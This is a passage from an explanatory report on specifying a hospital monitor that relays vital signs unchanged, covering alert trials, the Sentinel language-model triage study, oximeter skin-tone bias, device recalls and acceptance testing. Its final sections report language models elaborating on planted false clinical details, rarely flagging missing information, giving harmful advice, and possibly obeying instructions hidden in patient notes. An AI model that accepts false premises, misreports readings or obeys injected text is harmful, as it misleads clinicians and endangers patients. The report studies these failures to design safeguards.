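| Received naloxone | 37 | 55 |
| Received new oxygen therapy | 224 | 214 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The figures for naloxone, the opioid antidote, are the most relevant to the invented patient, but the trial was too small to show whether the difference was real. Khanna and colleagues also suggest that alarm fatigue may have weakened the response.

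The trial cannot show whether the benefit came from the alerts or the display, because patients got both or neither. The ward hid the readings for half the patients, but even then the devices sent alerts for extreme values, such as a saturation below 80% or a heart rate above 150. This hints that doctors are reluctant to use a completely silent system.

Other trials of continuous monitoring leave the same gap. Two Danish trials tested the WARD system, developed by Aasvang and Christian Meyhoff, the founders of WARD 24/7. According to its registration, Rigshospitalet's *Continuous Wireless Monitoring of Vital Signs and Automated Alerts*, the surgical trial compared real-time alerts with hidden monitoring, and its main measure was the total time patients spent with severely abnormal vital signs. The other trial's entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *automated alerts of patient deterioration vs routine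 monitoring of high risk patients*, describes 300 patients on medical wards, with active alarms in one group and none in the other. Aagaard and colleagues note that staff in both trials could also see the alert group's data.

The London trial, which is unrelated to the Danish system despite its similar name, enrolled 200 patients. It also gave staff either both the dashboard and the alarms or neither. None of the four trials compared the same readings on the same screens with and without an alarm, the comparison a hospital choosing a silent relay would need.

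Continuous monitoring has a modest record overall. Syan and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which monitored patients had fewer deaths, major complications and transfers to higher-level care, but none of these differences was significant. Their hospital stays were about two days shorter on average. The trials used different devices and limits, and the analysis did not account for who received the alarms or how they were supposed to respond.

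A Dutch-style compromise would be an alert that asks for an assessment instead of stating one.

*Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* describes SHEPHERD, a Dutch study in which software alerted the ward nurse when vital signs moved away from the patient's baseline. The nurse then took a full early warning score. For the invented patient, this would have included checking consciousness, the one item missing at 04:00. Three months after surgery, 39.1% of the alert group and 43.7% of the control group had a new disability. The difference may not be due to the alerts. Covid restrictions ended the study early, and all 230 patients in the alert group came from one hospital, so the researchers published only descriptive figures.

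### What happens after the alert

Three larger studies tested risk scores that use much more than vital signs, and they differ mainly in what followed when the score rose.

In *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration*, Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) used software to flag patients, and sent the senior nurse a text page about them on some wards but not on others. Flagged patients were at much higher risk, with 10.4% dying in hospital compared with 1.2% of the rest. But they were no less likely to die or go to intensive care when the nurse got the page.

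*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Specially trained nurses at another site reviewed automated alerts and contacted the hospital's rapid response staff, who followed a set procedure. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower than among similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The hospitals joined in stages and not at random, so other improvements could explain part of the difference.

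Elven Mitchell, a Kaiser nurse, estimated in Scientific American that about half of the central monitoring team's alerts were false. Mitchell said that bedside staff had to assess every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. Both accounts could be true, since a programme can save lives and still waste a lot of nurses' time.

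In the CONCERN trial, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomised 74 hospital units covering more than 60,000 hospital stays. Their score draws on how, and how often, nurses record their observations, and it appears in the electronic record. On units with the score, the risk of death was 35.6% lower, but unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% higher, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

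CONCERN is the strongest evidence here that software which interprets vital signs can save lives, and so a direct objection to a relay that gives neither scores nor alerts. Bailey's trial shows that an accurate alert can achieve nothing. Together they suggest that a hospital should design the response first and then choose the signal that starts it.

### Sentinel, an AI agent that decides for itself

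The most developed example of escalation on a system's own judgement is Sentinel, the AnsibleHealth software that Kim and colleagues evaluated. It gives a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, access to 21 tools for looking up a patient's diagnoses, drugs, notes and earlier readings. The model decides what to look up and then puts each reading into one of four classes:

- emergency, with contact within an hour;
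- urgent, within a day;
- monitor, with a review within two weeks;
- not an issue.

The team ran it on 500 past readings of blood pressure, oxygen saturation or weight that 340 patients had taken at home. Six clinicians classified the same readings, with three clinicians assigned to each reading, and the team treated the majority view as the right answer. It excluded 33 readings that had no majority, which left 467. Readings classified as emergency or urgent counted as needing action.

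| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needing action that it caught, of 104 | 92 | 102 |
| False alerts among the other 363 readings | 52 | 148 |

The choice between the two is less clear than the paper's strong support for Sentinel suggests. Sentinel raised 96 fewer false alerts but missed 10 more readings that needed action. For home patients with long-standing illness, the reduction in false alerts may be worth the extra misses. On a surgical ward at night, some hospitals would rather have the false alerts. Sentinel did better with the most serious cases, correctly classifying 23 of 24 emergencies, though it also labelled 33 other readings as emergencies.

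Kim and colleagues report that Sentinel beat every clinician at spotting both emergencies and readings that needed action, but their own table lists a nurse practitioner who caught 95% of the readings that needed action, against 90.9% for Sentinel. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the clinicians. Sentinel took about a minute and a half on each reading, while the clinicians worked from prepared summaries and typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds. Clinicians on a busy shift may not spend much longer, though.

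The answers treated as correct are uncertain, since all three clinicians agreed on only 43% of readings. Two doctors re-examined the 17 cases in which Sentinel's rating was furthest above the majority's and decided that none was a clear overreaction. However, they could read Sentinel's reasoning before deciding, which may have persuaded them.

AnsibleHealth paid for the study, its founder conceived it, and the six clinicians who set the standard were co-authors affiliated with the company. The evaluation was retrospective, so no patient's care changed and nobody knows whether Sentinel's calls would have prevented any harm. It also left out breathing rate, the reading that matters most for a patient on opioids.

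Consistency is also a concern for hospitals. Sentinel was run five times on each of 100 readings and gave the same class every time for 83 of them. For the other 17, whether or how soon a nurse got a call could depend on the run. Sentinel's 83% compares well with the clinicians, who agreed with themselves about 76% of the time, but a fixed threshold always gives the same answer. For now, the results justify a prospective trial of this design, but not yet using Sentinel to replace a threshold or a primary alarm on a ward.

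### What hospitals ask of nursing assistants and technicians

In US hospitals, nursing assistants already take vital signs without being allowed to assess patients, which is generally a licensed nurse's job. They are still expected to report a reading such as a breathing rate of 9. Federal rules require training for nursing home aides to cover taking and recording vital signs, recognising abnormal changes in the body, and the importance of reporting those changes to a supervisor.

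Telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens, have a similar role. *Association Between Off-site Central Monitoring Using Standardized Cardiac Telemetry and Clinical Outcomes* (Cantillon, Loy and colleagues, 2016) describes a Cleveland Clinic unit where technicians monitored patients in other buildings. They covered about 99,000 patients and sent about 410,000 notifications, roughly four per patient. Among 979 patients whose heart rate or rhythm changed in the hour before an emergency team was called, the technicians had given accurate notice for 772 (79%). They could also alert the emergency team directly, and did so for 105 patients.

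This precedent shows that a hospital can forbid someone to interpret a reading and still require them to report it if it is abnormal. They need a standard for "abnormal", which a nurse or a written rule supplies. Software can do the same by raising an alarm when a reading crosses a fixed threshold set by a clinician, rather than escalating on its own judgement.

The comparison has limits. An assistant will usually notice a loose probe and fix it before alerting anyone, and can also see that the patient is grey or hard to wake. Software that checks every reading against a limit can do neither, and it can produce far more reports than any assistant could. So the precedent supports letting a monitor report dangerous readings, but it does not show that the monitor's reports will be as sensible as a person's.

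### When a silent relay is defensible

A silent relay is defensible if three conditions hold, and the specification should state all of them.

The condition of **an independent primary alarm** is met when the patient is on a bedside monitor that sounds without the relay, has limits that suit the patient, and is where someone can hear it. It is not met if the patient has no monitor or if the monitor's limits are unsuitable. For example, a monitor with limits of 90% for saturation and 8 for breathing rate will be as silent at 04:00 as the relay.

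**A named person watches the display.** The rota lists individuals, rather than "the nursing team", as responsible for the display on each shift and during breaks. The person also needs time to look, which a nurse doing a drug round for 20 patients does not have. In the London trial, the alarm screen was beside the desk, and the nurse in charge had to log each alarm and tell the bedside nurse. A silent display needs an arrangement at least as clear, because nothing prompts the person to look at it.

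The hospital sets a **stated response time**, the longest acceptable delay between a dangerous reading and a nurse reaching the bedside, and measures actual delays day and night. If the watcher looks every 15 minutes and the nurse takes up to 5 minutes to arrive, the longest delay should be about 20 minutes. Measuring matters because actual delays can be much longer than planned. In the pilot that Syan and colleagues used to design their trial, the average response to an alarm took 154 minutes, which would bring a nurse to the invented patient at 06:34.

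A ward that cannot meet these conditions should add an alert that triggers at a limit a clinician has chosen, then specify and test the result as an alarm system, not a relay. A silent relay would be unsuitable for a patient on an opioid pump with no bedside monitor.

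## Getting every reading through unchanged and on time

If a nurse checks the screen at 04:00 but the saturation of 91% doesn't arrive until 04:20, or appears beside another patient's name, even a good plan for responding to it will fail. A specification therefore needs limits on error and delay that the hospital can test. To set them, the hospital has to know where a reading can go wrong, including before it reaches the relay.

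### From light to screen

The finger clip uses red and infrared light, which oxygen-rich blood absorbs differently from oxygen-poor blood. The oximeter's software converts the difference into a percentage. The result varies from one heartbeat to the next, so the software averages it over several seconds.

The length of that average can hide an event. Suppose the invented patient's saturation falls from 96% to 84% at 02:20 and recovers after 20 seconds. With a simple moving average over 8 seconds, the display reaches 84%. With a 60-second window, it never goes below 92%, because the window always includes at least 40 seconds at 96%:

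(40 × 96 + 20 × 84) ÷ 60 = 92

The surgeon asked for a call below 92%, so a nurse following that instruction would not call. If the saturation stayed at 84%, the 8-second display would drop below 92% after about 3 seconds and the 60-second display after about 20. But the longer window also flattens brief artefacts, so it causes fewer false alarms. Real oximeters generally use more complicated filters, but the trade-off is similar.

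The software also rejects parts of the signal that look like movement or a weak pulse. While it does, the device may hold the last good number, show dashes or add a warning symbol, depending on the model. Manufacturers keep revising this processing. Medtronic, for example, has introduced an oximetry system with a new "intelligent processor" that it says is more reliable across different patients and skin tones.

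The 91% is therefore already a calculated value when it reaches the relay, so "unchanged" can only mean unchanged since it left the device. The relay should not average the number again or try to remove artefacts. The specification should record each monitor's averaging time, because two monitors with different settings can show different numbers for the same patient.

| Step | What can alter the reading | What can delay it | What can lose it |
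|---|---|---|---|
| Light sensor | Movement, cold fingers, skin pigment | A weak pulse that takes time to detect | The clip falls off |
| Averaging | A long window flattens a short fall | The window has to fill with new values | A very short fall disappears |
| Artefact rejection | The device holds an old number | The signal takes time to settle | The software discards a real fall as movement |
| Network | A faulty conversion between message formats | Weak Wi-Fi or a queue of messages | The monitor's memory fills during an outage |
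| Database | Rounding, a wrong unit or a wrong patient | A backlog | A new value overwrites an old one |
| Screen | A narrow box cuts off a digit | Slow refreshing | The display freezes or crashes |

Readings can also arrive in the wrong order. If the Wi-Fi fails at 02:50 and returns at 04:01, the monitor may send the 04:00 reading first and the stored ones after it. Software that displays whichever reading arrived last could then replace the 91% from 04:00 with the 94% from 03:00. The display has to sort readings by measurement time.

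The interval between readings also matters. A relay that takes one reading every 15 minutes has about a 2% chance of catching a 20-second drop in a vital sign (20 seconds out of 900). The nurse would probably miss the drop even if every number on the screen were correct.

### Oximeters and darker skin

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs and scatters some of the oximeter's light, so many oximeters read too high on darker skin and can miss low oxygen. HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) describes a British study led by Daniel Martin that compared five fingertip models with blood tests from more than 900 intensive care patients. The team measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument and analysed over 11,000 measurements. All five models gave higher readings on darker skin than on lighter skin, by up to 1.5 percentage points on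 average, and they missed more low oxygen levels as skin tone darkened.

Even an average error of 1.5 points can put a reading on the wrong side of a limit. If the invented patient's oximeter showed 91% at 04:00 but read 1.5 points too high, the real saturation would be about 89.5%. A pump set to stop below 90% would keep running.

Infobae's *Oxímetro de pulso experimental preciso independientemente del tono de piel, según investigadores* (2026) also cites a 2020 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, which found that oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen in up to 17% of Black patients, three times the rate among white patients. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring sleep studies by oxygen level identified about 20% fewer of the breathing events seen in airflow among Black participants than among white ones. That study concerned sleep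 apnoea, but it is a reason for caution about using saturation alone to detect pauses in a patient's breathing overnight.

The FDA has proposed stricter testing of pulse oximeters, but its guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is still a non-binding draft marked "Not for implementation". The draft recommends how manufacturers should test and label their devices. The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without major changes, and it intends to review updated labels for them within 30 days. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising the guidance was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027.

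The FDA's 2013 recommendation that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones had a limited effect. According to Sleep Review, researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, and found at least one in only 25% of summaries since 2016. A manufacturer could have done the tests without mentioning them in the summary, but a buyer could not tell from that document. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* describes a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who welcome the FDA's new draft but warn that it could cause unintended harm unless the agency refines it.

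A hospital can ask suppliers for their test results now. For example, Philips (2026) reports a typical error of 1.6% for its new clip sensor, while the international standard allows up to 3%. It also reports that accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between its light-skinned and dark-skinned groups. These are the company's own results from tests at different oxygen levels, and they may not hold for very sick patients on a ward.

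The relay should not subtract 1.5 points from oximeter readings for patients with darker skin. That figure is an average across a group, and the error for one patient at one moment could be larger, smaller or in the other direction. The relay can pass on the make and model of the oximeter, so staff who know its weaknesses can check the patient or order a blood test.

### What has to travel with each value

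The relay has to carry at least six other pieces of information from the device to the screen with each reading, because a number such as "91" is not usable on its own.

| Information | For the 04:00 saturation | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient identity | Name and hospital number | Staff assess or treat the wrong person |
| Time of measurement | 04:00, with the date and time zone | A late reading looks current |
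| Source | Finger oximeter, with its model and averaging time | Staff cannot tell a sensor's reading from one that a nurse typed in |
| Unit | Per cent | A blood pressure of 114 mmHg could appear as 15.2, its value in kilopascals |
| Signal quality | Whatever the device reported | The 78% from a slipped probe looks as reliable as any other number |
| Status | Measured, missing or stale | An old number looks like a new one |

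Each reading must be stored with the time the device took it, not the time the message arrived, so the hospital should synchronise the device clocks and check them. The database should also store times in a form that daylight saving does not change, because 01:30 happens twice when the clocks go back in autumn, and a relay that stores only local time could put two readings in the wrong order.

The relay can pass on signal quality without interpreting the readings, provided that it repeats the device's own marker for each one. The marker describes the measurement, and the nurse decides how to interpret it. If the relay calculated its own quality score or hid readings marked as poor, it would be judging which readings deserved attention.

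### When the readings stop

If the invented patient's finger clip falls off at 03:05 and the relay keeps showing the last value, the nurse sees 94% at 03:30 and again at 04:00, when the real saturation is 91%. A repeated number is more misleading than a blank because it makes it look as if the patient has not changed.

Once a reading passes a fixed age, the relay should remove it from its usual place and show "No saturation reading since 03:00; last value 94%" instead. The age limit should depend on the feed's schedule, not on how ill the patient is. If a sensor is set to send a value every 15 minutes, a reading 20 minutes old is stale. A temperature that a nurse takes every four hours needs a longer limit.

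A note on the screen is not enough, because there may be nobody looking at it. The relay also needs an alert that calls someone when the feed fails. Even a ward that forbids clinical alerts needs this one, which is about the equipment rather than the patient. Without it, the person assigned to watch the display may not realize that it has stopped working.

The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* describes a recall prompted by this fault in apps for Dexcom's wearable glucose sensors. When certain parts of a sensor failed, the app stopped reporting glucose and showed a "Start Sensor" screen or a message that no sensor was active, but it did not sound the "Sensor Failed" alert. Users could go for a long time without readings or alarms and not know it. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category, although nobody had reported an injury.

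A relay that has crashed cannot report the crash, so the alert has to come from equipment that does not share the fault. Commonly, the relay sends a short "still running" signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alert after two missed signals. The display should also show a moving clock so staff can recognise a frozen screen.

Feed alerts can also cause alarm fatigue. If each of 30 patients dislodged a probe twice a day, staff would get 60 alerts a day from probes alone. A short delay before each alert would prevent alerts for probes that the patient or nurse fixes at once, and a server failure should produce one alert for the ward instead of 30. A hospital that still gets too many alerts should look for better probes before it turns the alerts off.

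### The Philips heart monitoring recall

A relay can also fail while it appears to be working. Philips runs a service, acquired with BioTelemetry, for patients who wear a heart monitor outside hospital. Software receives their electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings and sends events to a cardiology technician, who reviews whether they should be reported to the doctor who ordered the test.

According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some events that the software received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. These included ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. Some of the events met the criteria for notifying the doctor. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) says the failure happened because a step called "Secondary Analysis" was switched off. Philips called this a configuration issue, while the FDA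 listed the cause as "use error". The FDA can revise that finding until the recall ends. The two descriptions are compatible if someone chose the wrong setting.

Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended. The FDA made its public announcement on 13 January 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025). The recall covers 41,282 customers. The FDA knew of reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem. These reports do not show how many of those patients would have avoided harm if a technician had seen their recordings.

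Correcting the records also required work from the clinics. Each had to log in to a website and choose which patients' recordings Philips should reprocess. If reprocessing revealed an urgent event, Philips would include it in a summary report but would not notify the clinic through the usual channels.

The Philips software analyses heart rhythms, so it is not a relay-only monitor, and the step that was off was part of that analysis. But the failure kept patients' data from reaching a person, and delivering data to a person is a relay's whole purpose. A "still running" signal would not have revealed the problem, because the software was running. A daily comparison of events received with events reviewed might have revealed it, but software that filters events is meant to hold some back, so staff could have taken the gap for normal filtering.

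Faults are easier to detect in a relay-only monitor because it is supposed to display everything it receives on its schedule. Any difference between the number of values received and the number displayed is a fault.

### The Dexcom Follow outage

Dexcom's Follow app lets up to ten people see the glucose readings of someone who wears a Dexcom sensor. Many parents use it to get an alarm on their phone if a child's glucose falls at night. The service failed around midnight Eastern time on Friday 29 November 2019.

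Mukherjee (2019), in *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout*, reported that Dexcom posted one of its first notices on Facebook at 8:03 a.m. Pacific (11:03 a.m. Eastern) on Saturday, about 11 hours after the failure. Becker's Hospital Review gives the same time. Dexcom used Facebook because the app could not message users about an outage in real time. One parent wrote that their son had gone unattended from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. with no "no data" notification. MedTech Dive (2019) reported that Dexcom restored nearly normal service late on Monday 2 December, but that there was another brief disruption the next day.

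Accounts differ on who lost their alerts. Some press reports implied that the sensors had stopped warning the wearers themselves. Dexcom said in its *DXCM Q4 2019 Earnings Call* that the outage had affected family and friends who followed the readings through its apps. Crotti (2019), in *Dexcom CEO apologizes for remote monitoring outage*, also describes a loss of sharing. The relay probably failed while the sensors kept working, but a parent relying on it to monitor a sleeping child could still have missed an alert.

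Dexcom's explanation changed as it investigated. The company first blamed a server overload caused by a large backlog, and said it had released no update that could have caused the problem. Two weeks later, its chief executive, Kevin Sayer, said components added during a move to a new cloud service were badly configured and had failed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Dexcom CEO offers public apology after blood sugar monitor outage* places that move earlier in the year. Both statements can be true, since a change can cause a failure months later.

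As of 2 December, Mukherjee had found no reports of devastating health effects. But O'Connor (2019), in the New York Times, described a ten-year-old boy in Connecticut whose glucose fell to a dangerous level that Saturday morning. His mother's phone gave no alarm. His six-year-old brother heard him moaning at about 5 a.m. and screamed for help. Their parents raised his glucose with apple juice and sweets.

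Sayer called the delay in telling users "unacceptable" and promised messages inside the app and a web page showing the service's status. Dexcom soon launched the page. In its current advice, *My system seems to be experiencing an outage. What do I do?*, the company promises to update the page every two hours during a known interruption. A sleeping parent or a nurse on a drug round still needs a call, because a status page helps only someone who already suspects a fault.

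### An acceptance test with numbers

The hospital should test the relay with known values before a ward uses it. A ward that records five vital signs for each of 30 patients every 15 minutes produces 14,400 values a day (30 × 5 × 96), counting each blood pressure as one value and leaving out consciousness.

A supplier might offer a test of 3,000 values with no errors. If the relay's true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* values right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For 3,000 values the bound is 0.1%, so the test can't rule out about 14 wrong values a day out of 14,400, though the true rate may be much lower.

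To lower the bound to one wrong value a day, the system must relay about 43,200 values without an error, which is three days of the ward's output. A bound of one a week would take three weeks. If the test finds an error, the supplier should fix the cause and start again. A hospital that tolerated one error and kept counting would need about 68,000 values to reach the bound of one a day.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the test resembles real use. Software errors are often not independent. A wrong unit setting might affect every blood pressure from one model of monitor and none from another, so the test has to include every model on the ward. It also has to include rare values that three ordinary days might not produce, such as a breathing rate of 0 or a saturation of 100%, which needs an extra digit. The comparison should use the values shown on the screen, since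 a value can be correct in the database but displayed wrongly.

| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Send 43,200 known values from simulated monitors and compare each with the screen | No wrong, missing or invented value |
| Delay | Time every value from measurement to screen during normal operation | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 later than 60 seconds, and none later than 5 minutes |
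| Swapped patients | Simulate 3,000 bed moves, discharges and exchanges of monitors | No reading under the wrong name |
| Lost connection | Break the feed 300 times, spread across every link from probe to screen | Alert within 3 minutes and no old value shown as current |

The limits for delay and alerts are starting points that a hospital can change. For sensors that report only every 15 minutes, the three-minute alert depends on the "still running" signals. The relay's delay is only part of the wait. If the patient's saturation falls just after a reading, the next reading may come 15 minutes later and take another minute to appear. With the 20 minutes allowed for the watcher and the nurse, the total is 36 minutes, so shortening the interval between readings would help far more than speeding up the network.

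The delay test should also include a backlog, since a backlog overwhelmed Dexcom's servers. After an hour without a network, the monitors for the ward's 30 patients would hold 600 stored values. When they all reconnect at once, the newest readings should still appear within 60 seconds, and the stored ones should appear with their original times.

Swaps need their own test because each value in a swap is a correct reading from a real patient. If two patients' feeds changed places for an hour, the screen would show 40 plausible numbers under the wrong names. A tester can give each simulated patient a unique pattern, such as a pulse of 61 in bed 1 and 62 in bed 2, and then move the patients. The most important case is probably a monitor that goes from one patient to the next with the first patient's readings still in its memory. If no swap occurs in 3,000 moves, the upper bound on the swap rate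 is again 0.1% per move. On a ward with ten moves a day, that could still mean one swap every 100 days.

The 300 breaks in the connection show only that the alert fails less than about 1% of the time. Testers should unplug cables, switch off the Wi-Fi, stop the database and freeze the screen, because an alert that detects one kind of break may miss another.

### After launch and after every change

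Once the relay is in use, the hospital should keep counting how many values were due, received and displayed for each patient, using the relay's log. A ward-wide total is too crude, because one patient's readings make up only 480 of the 14,400 a day, or 3.3%. An alarm set for a 5% shortfall would not sound if one patient's readings were missing for a whole day.

Staff should also track the readings that take longest to arrive, the number of stale values, responses to feed alerts, clock drift and every correction to a patient's identity. The hospital can run known values through the live system all day under a clearly labelled fictional patient, with a separate program raising an alert if any value comes out wrong. Nurses can compare a few relay readings with bedside monitors on each shift. This helps find obvious faults, but at ten comparisons a day it would take 300 days to reach 3,000,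 so it isn't a useful way to show that errors are rare.

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that hospitals name who reviews monitoring results, who manages new versions and who makes the final safety decisions, and that they plan how to pause or withdraw a tool. Their advice draws on discussions with hospital leaders, developers and regulators, which don't prove that these steps reduce harm. They also stress reporting near misses. A nurse who notices the wrong name on the display and fixes it should report it even if no patient was harmed.

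The hospital should repeat the full acceptance test after any change to the relay, the database, the network, the display or the bedside monitors. New monitor software could alter how readings are averaged even if the relay stays the same. If a language model puts the readings into words, the hospital should also repeat the test after each new version of the model, which can introduce new errors.

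Two other Dexcom recalls involved faults that a quick retest can miss. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA highlights new Class I recall for Dexcom CGM app* describes an Android app version that could shut down without warning and stop every alert. More than 300 people had installed it before Dexcom halted the release. A ward can limit this risk by installing a new version for a few beds first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

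*FDA recall Z-1104-2020* (2020) describes the other fault, in which the low-glucose alarm in an iPhone app could fail if the user turned on a scheduling feature more than 30 days after installing the app. A week of testing on a fresh installation would have missed it. The hospital should therefore keep one test installation running for months and repeat the tests on it, including changes to settings that staff rarely use.

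## Using a language model to report the readings

A relay-only monitor does not need a language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely next words. Ordinary software looks up the 04:00 oxygen saturation in a database and displays it the same way every time.

The reasons to add a language model are mostly practical. A nurse who is changing a dressing can ask aloud for the saturation in their own words and hear the answer. At the end of a shift, a model can turn 12 hours of readings into a short handover summary. It can also translate for a nurse or patient who reads another language.

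Only answering a spoken question clearly counts as relaying. A summary fails the agreement question because someone has to choose what to mention. Translation is harder to classify. "91% on room air" has an exact equivalent in most languages, but a nurse's note that the patient is "settled" may not, and the translated word could suggest more or less concern than the nurse felt.

In each case, the hospital gives up some predictability because a language model can rephrase a reading. Ordinary software does not do this, although it can contain errors.

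### A summary with one wrong number

Suppose the nurse goes on a break at 04:10, and a model writes this summary of the invented patient's readings for the colleague taking over:

> Settled night on the opioid pump. She remains alert and her observations are stable, with saturation drifting slightly to 94%. Blood pressure 114/70, pulse 76, temperature 36.8 °C.

The 94% is a real reading from 03:00, but the latest is 91%. Nobody has checked since 03:00 whether the patient is alert. The breathing rate, which has fallen to 9, is missing. "Settled", "stable" and "slightly" are all reassuring judgements. The other numbers are correct, so a colleague who checked the pulse and blood pressure against the monitor might well trust the rest.

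Automated scoring can miss errors like these. Ye and colleagues report that human reviewers of machine-written summaries found invented details that the usual scores did not detect. Many of those scores count the words that a summary shares with a reference text. Changing 91% to 97% in "At 04:00 the saturation was 91% on room air" leaves eight of its nine words the same. The altered sentence would score 89% for overlap, but the nurse would read a normal saturation instead of a low one.

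Ye and colleagues also describe models that retrieve the right source but mix it with other sources or with what they learned in training, so a reader cannot trace each statement to its source. The 94% is a small example of this, a true value attached to the wrong hour.

According to the same survey, software that extracts medical terms from free-text notes often misses negations, misreads abbreviations and has trouble with misspellings. A relay that reads only the numbers from the monitoring devices avoids those problems.

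### Evidence from diagnosis and triage

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that language models are not yet safe for autonomous triage, in which software decides how urgently a patient needs care with little or no clinician involvement. Their July 2026 paper is a perspective article, so its error rates come from other people's studies. Eight of its 13 authors, including the corresponding author, list Atman Labs as an affiliation. Others work at hospitals and universities, including Oxford and Harvard Medical School. The authors declare no conflict of interest but do not explain what Atman Labs does, so readers cannot judge whether it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

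The authors say they are not concerned with tools to assist clinicians, but their evidence is still relevant to a relay because several of the studies tested what models do with false or missing information.

In one study, Omar and colleagues planted invented details in prompts, such as a laboratory value or a physical sign. The models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. On a separate benchmark of 10,932 items, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the question contained a plausible falsehood. False claims misled models most easily when written in authoritative clinical prose, the style hospital staff use. A nurse who wrongly believes the patient is on oxygen might ask, "What's her saturation on two litres?" A model could reply "91% on two litres" although the record shows she is breathing room air.

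Language models can also fail to flag that they have too little information to decide. In 1,000 simulated headache consultations, Auger and Scott gave the models varying amounts of the patient's history. The models flagged that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases with the full history, and in only 13.8% with 20% of it. The invented patient's consciousness check is missing, and its result could determine whether she needs an urgent review or an emergency call, so a confident answer to "Is she all right?" would also ignore missing information.

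Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a benchmark of 4,249 management decisions, in which 76.6% of the errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Leaving a breathing rate out of a summary is a different kind of omission, but both are harder to notice than a false statement because there is nothing on the screen to check.

Clinicians do not reliably catch a model's mistakes. In a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, a language model gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians adopted all or part of the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all encounters. A follow-up review found that no patient came to harm as a result.

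These figures don't measure how often language models misreport vital signs. Repeating five numbers is much easier than diagnosing a headache, and a current model with a short, clean record would probably get nearly all of them right. The evidence also doesn't show that language models are bad at medicine. Sivanathan and colleagues acknowledge that one model outperformed attending physicians on real emergency cases when clinicians had already prepared the records.

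Kim and colleagues' test of Sentinel came closer to testing a relay, because the model read patients' own measurements and records. But it measured the model's judgements of urgency, not whether the model copied the numbers correctly. The hospital therefore has to measure errors in its own relay, using known values as in the acceptance test.

### Why a general assistant adds judgement

Developers train general assistants to do more than a relay should. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to consider the goal behind a request as well as the request itself. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, for example, it should point out others it notices. A relay that behaved this way might tell a nurse who asked for the temperature that the breathing rate had fallen. Many nurses would be glad to know, but the relay would be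 interpreting the readings, and the hospital could not predict when it would do so.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer cultivating good judgement in a model to giving it strict rules, but they accept that rules make more sense when errors would be so harmful that people need to predict and check the model's behaviour. Monitoring a patient on an opioid pump at night seems a clear case.

The wording can also change without anyone at the hospital changing the system. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the version that developers build on. OpenAI said the model would more reliably put the most important information first when users asked for advice. This is useful in most conversations, but deciding which vital sign is most important is a clinical judgement.

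A spoken report can also interpret a reading through tone of voice. In June 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's voice mode subtler intonation and more expressive empathy, and warned that the update might occasionally cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch. If the voice says "ninety-one per cent" in a sorrowful tone, the nurse hears that the reading is bad. A relay that speaks should use the same flat voice for every value.

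### A fixed template and a checker

A safer design uses the model only to identify which reading the nurse wants. If the nurse asks, "What are her sats?", the system works like this:

1. The nurse has already selected the patient by scanning the wristband, so the model does not have to work out who "her" is.
2. The model receives the question but none of the readings. It returns one code from a fixed list, such as "saturation, latest", "all readings, latest" or "not a request for a reading".
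3. Ordinary code rejects anything that is not on the list. It then fetches the value from the record, with its unit, time and source.
4. A fixed template prints the answer: "Oxygen saturation: 91% on room air. Measured at 04:00 by finger oximeter."
5. A checker, which is also ordinary code, compares the text with the record. It blocks any number or clinical adjective that the record does not contain.
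6. If the text fails the check, the nurse sees the standard display of all the latest readings, and the log keeps the blocked text.

The model cannot misquote or comment on a reading it never receives, or follow an instruction hidden in patient notes that are kept from it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions in a document as information, not commands. But keeping the document away from the model is more dependable, just as removing its write access is more dependable than forbidding it to change doses.

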